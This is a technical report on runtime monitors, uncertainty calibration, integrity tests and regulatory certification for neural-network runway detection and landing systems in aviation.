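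Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss some errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) reports 54 tests of a simulated perfect detector. In 18 of them, the unfamiliar images showed objects for which the network had no category. In at least half of those 18, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network had made them on familiar images. The detector did worse when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or deliberately altered, and it also rejected many of these images that the network had classified correctly. The percentages don't carry over to runways, because the experiments used everyday pictures of things like cats and trucks. But a network would probably make errors on familiar runway images too, since networks are rarely perfect even on their own training data. One network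 in the study misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on.

Guérin and colleagues argue that engineers should judge a monitor by whether it rejects wrong outputs, however familiar the image is. They call an input "out-of-model-scope" if the network's output for it is wrong, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same definition. Dario and colleagues define three measures from this idea. Safety gain is the share of wrong outputs that the monitor rejects, residual hazard is the share of wrong outputs it accepts, and availability cost is the share of correct outputs it rejects. These measures must be considered together, because a monitor that rejected every output would have a perfect safety gain but be useless.

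One type of monitor checks the network's internal features. It is built from the numbers in the network's last layer before the output, recorded for every correct detection in training. These records are sorted into groups, and the range of each number is noted for each group. In flight, the monitor rejects a detection whose numbers fall outside the ranges of every group. Training images that the network got wrong are left out, as Guérin and colleagues recommend. In their tests, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, and the share of rejections that were justified stayed at 68%.

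Output monitors check whether the result is plausible, for example whether the runway has a sensible shape or suddenly vanishes between images.

| What the monitor checks | Sign of trouble | Wrong outputs it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Aircraft outside the approach cone | Errors inside the ODD, and conditions that no sensor measures, such as fog |
| Image | Unusual brightness or blur | Errors on ordinary-looking images |
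| Internal features | Values outside the range for correct detections | Another object that produces the same features as a runway |
| Output | Corners that do not fit the runway's shape | A consistent fit to the wrong runway |

### Calibrated uncertainty

A network can output an uncertainty with each corner, usually as a standard deviation in pixels. These uncertainties are calibrated if they match the size of the actual errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, this means that about 68% are within one standard deviation and 95% within two. Engineers also want the uncertainties to be small, a quality called sharpness, because a network whose errors were about 20 pixels could output an uncertainty of 20 pixels every time and be perfectly calibrated but no use for landing.

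*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* trains a network for both with a single loss function. For an error e and a stated standard deviation σ, a loss of this kind is

e²/(2σ²) + ln σ

When the error is 2 pixels, the loss is 7.3 if the network predicts an uncertainty of 0.5 pixels, 2.1 if it predicts 8 pixels, and 1.2, the minimum, if it predicts 2 pixels. Training therefore pushes the predicted uncertainty towards the typical size of the error on similar images.

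The team's monitoring network had a mean error of 0.8 pixels on LARD images, and its predicted uncertainty was typically about 1 pixel. The uncertainties were slightly too small, and the team suggests increasing them by about 20%. The team chose its validation images at random, so some may show the same runways as the training images, and the uncertainties may be much less accurate on new runways. In the FAA and Daedalean project, only 23% of errors on new runways were within the predicted uncertainty. Dario and colleagues avoid overlap between training and validation runways by splitting the dataset by runway.

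The *Predictive Uncertainty* paper acknowledges that a network may be confident but badly wrong on unfamiliar images. Its monitor therefore also checks the predicted runway corners against the runway's known shape.

### RAIM for satellites and runway corners

This check comes from Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM), the standard way for an aircraft's satellite receiver to detect a faulty signal. A receiver measures its distance to each satellite and solves for four unknowns: its three position coordinates and its clock error. Four distances can fit a solution exactly even if one is wrong, but with a fifth, a faulty distance usually leaves a mismatch that no solution can remove.

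The 2025 adaptation treats the runway corners like satellites. The solver still fits a pose to the four corners, but gives less weight to uncertain ones. The residuals are the differences that remain between the network's corner positions and those the fitted pose predicts. The monitor divides each residual by its stated uncertainty, squares the results and adds them up.

If the errors follow the stated bell curves, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution, whose shape depends on the number of spare measurements, called degrees of freedom. Four corners supply eight coordinates for the six unknowns of the pose, so two degrees of freedom are left. With two, the chance that noise alone pushes the sum above x is e^(−x/2). For a false alarm rate of 0.001, the threshold is therefore about 13.8. (The paper's printed algorithm has the comparison backwards and would reject good fits, but its text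 describes the test correctly.)

If the inertial sensors supply the aircraft's attitude, only the three position coordinates are unknown and the test has five degrees of freedom. Noise then leaves larger residuals, so the threshold rises to about 20.5. But the test is more powerful, because the solver has fewer ways to adjust the pose to fit a wrong corner.

The team tested the monitor with an artificial fault in which the network places the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The residuals were clearly larger than in normal cases, so the monitor could reliably tell the two apart. This is a good result because the fault would be hard to spot from the network's confidence, but the test covered only one fault of one size.

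The test also depends on the stated uncertainties. If they are too small by a factor of 1.2, the sum grows by a factor of 1.44, and the false alarm rate rises from 0.001 to about 0.008. If a corner network were as overconfident as Daedalean's was on new runways, its errors would be about 3.4 times larger than stated, and the monitor would reject more than half of all images. Uncertainties that are too large cause fewer false alarms but let more faults through.

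### Errors that leave no residual

The solver treats any error that a change of pose could have caused as a real change of pose. For example, suppose a camera with a focal length of 7,350 pixels views a 3 km runway from 1 km before the threshold. If the network places all four corners 10 pixels too far to the right, the image looks as if the camera had turned about 0.08 degrees to the left. A solver estimating the full pose reports that turn, and almost no residual remains. *Predictive Uncertainty* acknowledges that its test gets worse as the corner errors become more correlated, and that it can't detect a fault at all when they are perfectly correlated.

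Knowing the attitude exposes this particular error. With the attitude fixed, the solver can fit the shift only by moving the aircraft's estimated position sideways. One metre of sideways movement shifts the near corners by 7.4 pixels but the far ones by only 1.8, so no sideways movement shifts all four equally. The best fit puts the aircraft 1.6 metres to one side. If the stated uncertainty is 1 pixel, the sum of squared residuals is then about 106, far above the threshold of 20.5.

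However, the attitude then has to be extremely accurate. A heading error of 0.05 degrees, which a slightly misaligned camera could cause, has the same effect as shifting every corner by 6.4 pixels. The sum would be about 44, so the monitor would raise an alarm even though the network had made no mistake.

Neither version would detect that the network has located the corners of an identical parallel runway instead of the intended one, because those corners fit the expected shape perfectly and the attitude is correct. Satellite receivers have a similar weakness, because a spoofer that counterfeits every signal consistently also leaves no residual.

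When two corners are wrong, the other two supply only four reliable coordinates for six unknowns, so some combinations of errors leave no residual. The simulated 184-metre fault displaced two corners and was easy to detect, but the monitor could miss other two-corner faults.

### Protection levels

An output that passes the residual test may still contain an error of unknown size. In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) derive protection levels for the runway problem. A protection level is a bound on the error that holds with a stated probability even if a fault has gone undetected. The aircraft compares it with the alert limit, the largest error allowed for the operation. If the protection level is larger, the system reports that it is unavailable and the crew uses other instruments.

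A bound is possible only if the faults are restricted in some way, because a fault that the pose absorbs completely could be any size. The calculation therefore starts with a list of fault hypotheses, each specifying which corners are wrong. With four corners and a full pose, it can cover only one wrong corner at a time. Bruvik and colleagues assume that each corner has a 10⁻⁴ probability of being wrong, independently of the others, so the four single-corner hypotheses have a total probability of about 4×10⁻⁴.

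They allow a probability of 10⁻⁵ that the error exceeds the protection level without an alarm. They assign half to ordinary noise and half to undetected faults. For noise, 5×10⁻⁶ corresponds to about 4.6 standard deviations. For faults, they divide 5×10⁻⁶ by the probability of a fault, 4×10⁻⁴, and get 0.0125, so the residual test may miss at most one fault in 80. They then calculate the largest effect a fault can have on the residual and still be missed that often. With their alarm threshold, this is about seven times the pixel noise.

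The remaining step is to convert this into a pose error. For each corner, they find the direction of error that changes the pose most while leaving the smallest residual. The protection level for each axis, such as height, is

PL = gλ + ks

Here g is the largest pose error per unit of residual, λ is the residual effect of about 7, k is 4.6, and s is the standard deviation of the pose estimate along that axis. The calculation is deliberately cautious because it adds the worst undetected fault to the worst plausible noise.

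The team illustrated the method on a simulated runway 3 km long and 50 metres wide, with 1 pixel of noise in each coordinate. The table gives the protection levels at a distance of 2 km.

| Direction | Solving for the full pose | Attitude known |
|---|---|---|
| Along the approach | Over 700 m | Below 140 m |
| Sideways and height | 24 to 52 m | About 2.5 m sideways, 6 m in height |

If the operation could tolerate a height error of 20 metres, for example, the system would be unavailable at 2 km when solving for the full pose but available if the attitude were known. Errors in distance along the approach also matter because the correct height depends on distance. On a 3-degree path, a 700-metre distance error changes the target height by 37 metres. Position along the approach is the least certain because, in a head-on view, moving forward and pitching the nose shift the corners in almost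 the same way.

Protection levels shrink as the aircraft gets closer and the corners spread apart in the image. They are also proportional to the pixel noise, so a network that understates its uncertainty by a factor of 3.4 would make them too small by the same factor. This is dangerous on any image that passes the residual test.

At 1 km, adding keypoints along the runway's edges reduces the protection level along the approach from over 400 metres with four points to about 32 metres with 20, and below 26 metres with 30. Most of the improvement comes from the first few extra points, because the test is weak with four points, when it has only two degrees of freedom. With many points, quadrupling their number roughly halves the noise part of the protection level and cuts the fault part by about 65%. This assumes that the points have independent errors, but a shadow along one edge could displace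 every point on it.

Independence is the weakest assumption about faults as well. If the network mistakes the edge of a taxiway for the edge of the runway, that one mistake misplaces two corners, and the formula gives it a probability of 10⁻⁸. Choosing the wrong runway misplaces all four corners, and the formula gives that a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. At airports with parallel runways, the true probability could be many orders of magnitude higher. The 10⁻⁴ probability of misplacing a single corner is also an assumption. Satellite operators have historical records of faults, but Bruvik and colleagues point out that nobody has comparable statistics for neural networks.

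The protection levels depend at least as much on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve as on the allowed risk. Under that assumption, making the allowed risk 50 times smaller would raise the protection levels by only about a fifth, because a bell curve predicts very few large errors. In the taxiing study by Asaadi and colleagues, errors beyond two standard deviations were nearly twice as common as a bell curve predicts. The protection level relies on the curve out to 4.6 standard deviations, where the mismatch could be far worse.

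The runway example tests only the mathematics and the geometry. The simulation calculated the true corner positions and added random noise, without using a neural network or camera. Bruvik and colleagues leave measured fault rates, the removal of faulty corners and tests on real runway images to future work. Neither their paper nor the 2025 study of the residual test reports a flight test.

### Content and style inside the network

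In its guidance, EASA also asks for monitoring of a network's internal representation of the scene, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (May 2026) proposes a way to do it. Its network divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers, which an engineer can't interpret directly. An algorithm found 512 recurring patterns in these numbers, and some combination of eight patterns closely approximates the numbers for any patch.

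They then counted how often each pattern occurs in images from X-Plane, Google Earth Studio, ArcGIS and Bing Maps. Patterns that occur about equally often in all four count as content, since the sources have the runway scene in common. Patterns concentrated in one or two sources, such as a simulator's textures, count as style. The team measured how unevenly a pattern occurs by dividing the standard deviation of its four rates by their mean. A pattern that occurs in 9%, 10%, 10% and 11% of patches scores about 0.07, and one that occurs in 1%, 1%, 1% and 37% scores about 1.6. They set the boundary at the median score, so half of the patterns will always count as content.

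The strongest examples fit these labels, with content patterns appearing on threshold markings, runway edges and the horizon. In the network's last layer, 82% of the weight was on content patterns, which suggests the network relies mostly on the runway scene. But a version trained from scratch had a similar share, 80%, and a median error of 3.2 pixels instead of 1.9, so a high share of content doesn't show that a network is accurate.

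The monitor checks which patterns are active in an image, adds up a score for those that support a prediction, and rejects the image if the score is too low. A fitting procedure selected about 34 of the 512 patterns for this, 78% of them content patterns. The team calls this out-of-model-scope monitoring, but uses the term differently from Guérin and colleagues. Here an image is out of scope if it lacks the features the network relies on, whether or not the output is wrong.

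The monitor achieved an AUROC of 0.96. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen good image scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It doesn't measure performance at any particular threshold. If the scores of good and bad images followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that rejected 1% of good images would still accept about 44% of bad ones.

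The test images were also artificial. The good ones were crops of LARD 2.0 images that contained the runway, and the bad ones were crops with all four runway corners outside the frame. The experiment therefore mostly tested whether the monitor could detect a runway in view, which is much easier than detecting whether the corners are accurate. The monitor would be useful if the runway finder had cropped the wrong part of the image, but the result does not show whether it would catch a corner misplaced by five pixels in haze. A parallel runway would also probably activate the same content patterns as the right one.

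The paper acknowledges that if all four image sources share a feature, such as clear skies, the method would wrongly classify it as content. The paper also covers only one task and one type of network. The method's main advantage over other detectors is that it shows which expected features are missing, so an engineer can investigate a rejection.

### Cross-checks with satellites and inertial sensors

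A position from a source other than the camera can reveal errors that a check of the runway's shape can't. If two parallel runways are 200 metres apart, a satellite position accurate to 10 metres is enough to show that the camera system has detected the wrong one. But it can't confirm that the position estimated from the camera's images is accurate to 2 metres.

Thys and colleagues design a system that runs two navigation solutions in parallel, one using satellite, inertial and altimeter data and the other using camera, inertial and altimeter data. The aircraft uses the satellite solution until that service is officially lost, then switches to the camera solution. A single filter fed by every sensor would be simpler, but camera faults would use up part of the integrity budget and force stricter requirements on the satellite signals. Keeping the solutions separate also lets the aircraft compare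 them while both are working.

Comparing two position solutions can show that one is wrong, but not which one. If a spoofer slowly drags the satellite position to one side, a correct camera estimate may look like the faulty one. Inertial sensors can help for a short time because they need no outside signal. At the average drift rate in the magnetic navigation test by Hager and colleagues, the inertial position would drift about 12 metres during a 150-second approach, which is small enough to tell parallel runways apart. Inertial sensors would also reveal a camera estimate that jumped 100 metres between images, but a slowly growing error could be mistaken for inertial drift.

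The two solutions can still share a cause of error. Both use the same inertial sensors and altimeter, so a fault in any of these instruments could shift both solutions. Outdated runway coordinates could cause errors in both the position solver and the residual test. Adding more networks to the same camera would not help if the lens were dirty.

The more often the camera is wrong, the larger the share of its errors the monitor must catch. Thys and colleagues assume 1.6×10⁻⁴ camera failures per approach, slightly more than an earlier study suggested, and allow a total integrity risk of 2×10⁻⁷ per approach. They assign 4×10⁻⁸ of this to noise, which leaves 1.6×10⁻⁷ for camera failures. (The article prints 1.6×10⁻⁸, but that and the noise share don't add up to the total.) The monitor may therefore miss at most one failure in 1,000. If the camera were wrong once in 100 approaches, the monitor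 could miss only about one failure in 60,000. Thys and colleagues note that cameras lack the decades of operating experience that would establish the real rate.

They also assume that the onboard equipment measures correctly unless a sensor or processor fails, and they leave those failures to certification rather than to the navigation monitor. That assumption doesn't fit a neural network well, because the network can misplace a corner while all the equipment works.

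### False alarms and the fallback

An alarm is only useful if the aircraft can do something safe afterwards, and too many false alarms can make a system unusable. Thys and colleagues allow false alarms to interrupt the camera solution in about 3% of approaches. This limit covers the last 15 seconds, so a monitor that runs once a second can have a false alarm rate of about 0.002 per check. The residual test's rate of 0.001 is below that. But if the monitor checked 30 images a second and raised an alarm whenever it rejected one, the chance of a false alarm in those 15 seconds would be about 36%, assuming independent errors.

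Waiting for several rejections in a row reduces false alarms but delays real ones. An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second on a 3-degree path descends about 11 metres in three seconds. That delay may be acceptable at a height of 200 metres but not at 15.

Interruptions to the camera are more tolerable when it is only a backup. Thys and colleagues allow it to be unavailable in 8% of approaches, including the 5% they attribute to weather. Because guidance is lost only if satellites and camera fail together, they can permit satellite interruptions 12.5 times as often, at 10⁻³ per approach. Averaging over all weather may overstate the benefit. In clear weather, pilots who lose satellite guidance can often land by eye. In fog, when the crew most needs the backup, neither they nor an ordinary camera can see the runway. Infrared cameras, which the design also permits, might reduce this problem.

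The design covers the approach only down to decision altitude, the height at which the crew must see the runway or climb away. Above that height, a missed approach is a reasonable fallback because it requires a safe climb path but not an accurate position relative to the runway. The inertial sensors and altimeter can support the climb after the camera has failed. An aircraft without a pilot would have to start the climb automatically, and repeated false alarms could use up its fuel.

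An automatic landing in fog is harder, since the pilots can't take over by eye close to the ground. The aircraft may still be able to climb away until very late, but only if the alarm comes in time. After touchdown, climbing away may no longer be possible, so a system like the runway alignment design by Paul and colleagues needs another working source of guidance until the aircraft stops. During taxiing, stopping is usually safe, but the aircraft needs room, and the fallback that Chakraborty and colleagues tested braked very gently.

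## What must be shown before a learned component is certified?

Monitors and fallbacks limit the harm from a wrong output, but an airline can't use a learned component for navigation until a regulator has accepted the evidence for it. Certification is the regulator's finding that a product meets the applicable requirements. The applicant, usually the manufacturer, proposes a means of compliance, a method for showing that the product meets each requirement.

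Regulators and manufacturers have not yet agreed on the means of compliance for learned components. Bezzecchi and colleagues call EASA's approach "standards-first" and the FAA's "applications-first". EASA has written general guidance ahead of the first approvals, while the FAA has worked out with individual applicants what evidence is required.

### EASA's special condition and concept papers

When a product has a feature that the existing specifications don't cover, a regulator can add requirements in a special condition. EASA did this for machine learning in 2022 with SC-AI-01. *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, the UK CAA's version of the text, treats two paragraphs of the specifications for small aeroplanes as inadequate for systems whose behaviour comes from data. Those paragraphs require equipment to work as intended and its more serious failures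 to be rarer. According to CAPA, EASA has also worked on special conditions for large aeroplanes.

EASA sets out the evidence it expects in a series of concept papers. It describes Issue 2 as a first set of usable objectives and not as definitive guidance. EASA can still apply the material to a project through a certification review item, a document in which the agency and the applicant settle a question the existing rules leave open. In Issue 2, EASA tries out the objectives on several use cases, including Daedalean's landing guidance and Boeing's automated taxiing, but it applied the guidelines only partially, so these are demonstrations and not approvals.

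| Document | Date | Scope | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special condition SC-AI-01 | 2022 | Machine learning in small aeroplanes | Available for individual projects |
| Concept paper, Issue 2 | March 2024 | Machine learning that assists people or works with them | Non-binding guidance |
| NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | General requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation | Comments closed in March, EASA's responses pending |
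| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 3 | 3 June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation | Comments closed on 12 August |
| Second proposed amendment | Planned for 2026 | Applies the general requirements to each area of aviation | Still to come |

A notice of proposed amendment (NPA) is the draft that EASA publishes before changing its rules. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 108 covers aviation. *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, from Avionics and Testing Innovations, gives the proposal's technical scope as supervised and unsupervised learning. In supervised learning, every training example comes with the correct answer, as in all the runway and taxiing networks described so far. The proposal doesn't yet change the rules for aircraft. AVweb reported on 10 September 2026 that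 this change depends on the second proposal.

EASA grades AI systems by the authority people give them. At Level 1, the system assists a person who makes every decision. At Level 2, it can act under human oversight, and at Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. These levels are separate from design assurance levels (DALs). A camera system that only displays a position to the pilots is Level 1, but it might still need DAL B if the pilots relied on it in fog.

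### The limit on critical components

Issue 2 excludes the components whose failure would be most serious. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as initially accepting only applications whose learned component contains no DAL A or B items. They attribute this limit to a lack of operating experience and accepted assurance techniques.

This excludes much of what researchers hope to build, including the runway alignment system by Paul and colleagues and any sign-reading network that guides an aircraft that taxis itself. An automatic landing system that relied only on a camera would almost certainly need one of these levels too.

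The later proposals still include some kind of limit. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes its proposed framework as "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems". It is unclear from this statement whether DAL B is still excluded, because the level is not specified.

The June 2026 concept paper might offer a way around the limit. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters, describes a "net safety benefit" rule. If a system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, its required assurance level could drop by one, for example from DAL B to DAL C. An EASA board would judge each case. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, and it could not take the level below a set floor.

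This idea has some logic, because a camera that backs up satellite guidance may prevent more accidents than it causes. But the benefit is hard to estimate before the system has flown, and the reduction would require less evidence at that stage. The blog post is also a secondary source for a draft that EASA may still change. Until EASA publishes something firmer, it is safer to assume that learned components are still not allowed at DAL A and B.

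### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements becoming more detailed down the left side and the tests for each level running back up the right. Training doesn't fit this diagram because nobody writes detailed requirements for a network's weights. EASA therefore adds a second V for data and training, which turns the diagram into a W. The activities in this second V, called learning assurance, are meant to show that the developers have found and corrected errors in training, and that the model performs as required on inputs it was not trained on.

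The first step is to derive the component's requirements from those of the aircraft. Pai's No Entry sign detector, for example, must not miss the sign in more than one image in ten, within an operational design domain (ODD) that might include daylight and light haze. mefby reports that the June 2026 concept paper treats the ODD as a "proxy" for traceability. Developers can't trace an output to a written rule, so they show that the component produced it under the declared conditions. This is a weak substitute, because unfamiliar images also occur inside the ODD.

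The applicant next defines quality requirements for the data, such as completeness and correct labels, and verifies that the data meet them, under objectives DM-07 and DM-08 of the concept papers. For the sign detector, this could mean counting the images of signs in haze and having a second person check a sample of the labels. The applicant also documents every step from the raw images to the installed model. If the detector later misses faded signs, an investigator can check whether the training set contained any.

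Training needs little direct evidence. If the applicant claims that the training software reliably produces a good model, objective LM-03 requires the applicant to qualify that software, which means showing that it can be trusted for the purpose. EASA would prefer that the applicant not rely on this claim. The same principle applies to other tools. EASA (2026), in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, writes that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

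The applicant then tests the trained model. Objectives LM-02 and LM-05 call for suitable performance measures and for tests on independent data that reflect the conditions of use. LM-04 calls for quantified generalisation bounds. Pai's calculation for the sign detector suggests that such bounds are achievable for a lenient requirement, with about 26,000 independent images, but quickly become impractical for stricter ones.

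EASA also expects evidence of robustness to both small disturbances, such as camera noise, and abnormal conditions. It set several of these objectives before there was an agreed way to meet them. The MLEAP research project has since investigated practical methods for generalisation, robustness and data completeness.

In the second half of the W, the developers put the model on the aircraft. Under LM-06, the applicant must document any conversion and show that it does not degrade the model. Suppose the sign detector misses 9.8% of images on the developers' workstation and 10.3% on the aircraft's computer, where it uses numbers with fewer digits. Only the workstation version meets the requirement. Running both versions on the same images would show the difference directly. If the manufacturer later changes the computer, it has to work out which evidence it must produce again.

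### Explanation and monitoring

EASA asks for two kinds of explanation. Engineers and investigators need to understand why a model produces its outputs, while pilots need information they can use in time. For a runway detector, the engineers' version might be a heatmap, an image that highlights the pixels that most influenced the output. The pilots' version might only be a message that the camera position is unavailable because the system can't confirm the runway.

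A heatmap can reveal that a network relies on the wrong part of the scene, but it can't show that a measurement is accurate. The highlighted pixels may lie along the runway's edges while the estimated corner is five pixels out, which could mean an error of hundreds of metres in distance. Where developers can't fully explain a model, EASA expects them to add other safety measures.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, this would exclude most neural networks, whose calculations are easy to track but hard to understand. The association also wants AI systems certified to the same standards as any other aircraft system, which is an easier demand to meet.

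Developers must also keep collecting evidence after approval. EASA told Halldale that organisations would have to define performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records for investigations. For a camera-based landing system, a useful indicator would be the difference between the camera and satellite positions on each approach. A gradual increase at one airport might mean its runway markings have worn away. Certified systems would not be allowed to learn in service, so developers would have to retrain the model on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled change. This restriction would rule out the magnetic navigation filter by Hager and colleagues in its present form, because its network learns throughout the flight.

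### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA began examining learned components around 2021, met with industry, and in 2024 published a roadmap that sets out principles instead of detailed requirements. Under the roadmap, applicants should use existing safety processes and depart from them only where they are clearly inadequate. The first approvals should involve frozen models in less critical roles, such as advice to pilots at DAL D. Experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights can provide early experience. The roadmap also discourages describing AI as if it were a person, because the people who design and build it must remain responsible for it.

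The FAA writes in *Technical Discipline*, a web page on its machine-learning work, that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". This is compatible with the roadmap, though it seems to conflict with it, if the analysis of the whole aircraft stays the same and only the evidence about the model changes. The FAA and NASA are considering the Overarching Properties as another basis for approval.

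The FAA settles the details for each project in an issue paper, which records a certification question that the existing rules don't answer and how the agency and the applicant agree to resolve it. This lets both sides discuss a real component with known inputs and a known use, but an agreement about one component may be of little help in certifying another. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend publishing more detailed issue papers for common uses, so that later applicants know what to expect.

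The FAA has told industry in meetings that it wants evidence on six characteristics of a trained model. Each applicant would turn these into requirements for its own component. The examples in the table are for a network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centreline.

| Characteristic | What it covers | Example of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement between the model's outputs and the expected outputs in the data | Average error on the recorded taxiway images |
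| Behaviour | Outputs inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Estimates in daylight, and at night if the ODD excludes night |
| Expected error | Statistical error when the model makes predictions | Error on images from taxiways that the developers had not used |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | How often the true distance lies within the stated range |
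| Sensitivity | Change in the output when the input changes slightly | Shift in the estimate when the image becomes 5% brighter |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid inputs by the data | Number of images for each combination of light, cloud and position |

Precision and expected error can differ a great deal. In the flight test project with Daedalean, the network's median error was about ten times larger on new runways than on real images close to its training data. The smaller error resembles precision, and the larger one resembles expected error. The network would have met a requirement for precision alone, even though it did not work well at new airports.

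The definition of behaviour is less satisfactory. It counts every output inside the operational design domain (ODD) as intended, even wrong ones, and only outputs outside it as unintended. If the ODD includes light haze, a missed sign in haze would count as intended behaviour with an error. The applicant would have to catch that error through the other characteristics, particularly data completeness.

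The FAA's list also contains no pass marks, so an applicant has to derive them from the safety analysis, as Pai did for the sign detector. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a final report on work that ended in September 2024, still finds uncertainty about how to certify such applications with confidence.

### The joint standard

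Both regulators accept DO-178C for software, so a manufacturer can use much the same evidence in Europe and the United States. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, formed in 2019, is writing a standard intended to do the same for learned components. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983.

The draft introduces the machine learning constituent, a package containing one or more models and the data processing they need. A constituent, such as a runway detector that runs partly on a graphics processor, can contain several pieces of software and hardware, or it can be a small part of one program. Engineers develop and verify the constituent through the W-shaped process, then build its software and hardware to the existing standards.

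Developers need this extra layer because tests of the separate pieces could miss a change in the model. Even if every software function multiplies and rounds exactly as specified, the accumulated rounding could move an estimated runway corner. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that developers have to compare the installed model with the trained one after integration.

In *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides for an FAA meeting, the SAE International and EUROCAE committee describes the seventh draft of the standard. The draft covers only frozen models from supervised training, at DAL C or below. Applicants still start with a functional hazard assessment, and they can't use the standard if the assessment assigns the component a higher level. The committee has not agreed on guidance for DAL A or B. The first issue also excludes information security and human factors, which EASA's framework covers,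 so compliance with ED-324 would not meet all of EASA's expectations.

The standard, ED-324, is late. An earlier version of EUROCAE's committee page gave the end of 2025 as the target for publication. By August 2025, after a first ballot at SAE had produced about 1,800 comments, the committee was aiming for June 2026. The current page, *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The target for a companion report on use cases has moved from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027. Until ED-324 is published, applicants can follow its ideas but can't claim compliance with it.

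EASA is mainly concerned about this timing because it wants the standard to support the rules it is writing under the AI Act. It also wants ED-324 to keep covering both aircraft and air traffic control systems, to address the whole constituent as well as its models, and to reflect experience from a wide range of projects. The FAA's more fundamental objection is that the standard puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model.

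If the regulators don't agree, manufacturers may have to produce two sets of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who all work for manufacturers, expect the cost to discourage the use of learned components. They suggest joint pilot projects and greater use of the existing agreement under which the two regulators recognise each other's findings. They also advise developers to prepare to meet the stricter requirement on each point.

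### Which systems have approval?

The runway sign classifier by Dmitriev and colleagues is a research exercise, but it shows why the step from DAL D to DAL C matters. At DAL C, but not at DAL D, DO-178C requires the two practices that neural networks undermine: structural coverage and linking source code to detailed requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues first worked out how a single network could comply at DAL D, then argued that their pair of different networks, each at DAL D, could together meet DAL C.

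An applicant might have trouble repeating this argument. Neither regulator will lower a learned component's level merely because it is part of a larger system. Aviation guidelines do allow lower levels for independent parts, but the applicant would have to show that the two networks rarely make the same mistake, which Dmitriev and colleagues didn't measure.

Collins Aerospace has gone further with a regulator, using its recommended cruise level function as a trial because a pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins began with a white paper describing the network and its ODD, the training data and procedure, and the test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy existing requirements, and the FAA approved the resulting issue paper. The issue paper applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment.

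The FAA approved a means of compliance, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report no approval of a product that contains the network. They still conclude from the project that new machine-learning algorithms "can be certified under existing processes". That conclusion is premature, and one of the three authors works for Collins.

The function is also a weak precedent for networks that process camera images. The network replaces a conventional algorithm, so developers can presumably run that algorithm to get the right answer for any new input. If a similar function had five numerical inputs, testing every combination of 30 values for each would take 24.3 million runs, which an ordinary computer could manage. A runway detector has no older algorithm that always gives the right answer, and no grid of tests could cover its possible images.

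PilotEye, developed by Daedalean and the avionics company Avidyne, uses cameras to detect other aircraft and alert the pilot. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to formally approve its first AI systems by the end of 2025, and EASA's programme manager thought a traffic detection system like PilotEye might follow early in 2026. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected runway overrun alerting to be certified first and traffic detection second, both within about a year.

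PilotEye's approval remains unconfirmed. These forecasts are not evidence of a certificate, and the programme manager's remark could equally describe a competitor's product. In September 2026, EASA still described AI that assists aircrew as something the industry was exploring. Its list of recent activities contains no certified product, but the list consists of documents and research, so it might have omitted a certificate.

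A runway overrun alerting system predicts where a landing aircraft will stop and warns the crew if the runway is too short. Embraer obtained European approval for such a system in July 2026. Dubois's forecast about this type of system makes it plausible that Embraer's contains a learned component but does not establish that it does, and manufacturers have built others with conventional equations for years. The approval should therefore not yet count as the first for a learned component. If the system does contain one, the network may well process a few numbers, such as speed and height, instead of images, which would make it closer to the Collins function than to a runway detector.

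| System | Learned component | Approval status |
|---|---|---|
| Runway sign classifier | Two neural networks | None; research exercise |
| Collins recommended cruise level | One compact neural network | FAA approved the means of compliance; no reported product approval |
| PilotEye | Camera-based traffic detection | Unconfirmed |
| Embraer runway overrun alerting | Unconfirmed | European approval, July 2026 |

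### Judging the process or the finished model

Regulators already accept conventional software on the basis of a disciplined development process. The case for judging learned components by their development process starts from this precedent, and ED-324 applies the same reasoning to training.

One important difference is that reviewers can find a mistake in conventional code by reading it, before anyone tests it, but they can't find one by reading a network's weights. A team can follow a careful process and still produce a network that relies on incidental features of the scene. Daedalean's experience supports the FAA's objection, because its developers checked their labels and the coverage of their data, but only tests of the model showed how badly it did on new runways.

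Tests of the finished model also depend on the development process, because that process produces the test data. A regulator who saw only the final scores would not notice if the training and test labels shared an error, or if the developers had split a single flight recording between the two sets. An auditor who examined how the developers collected and divided the data could find both problems.

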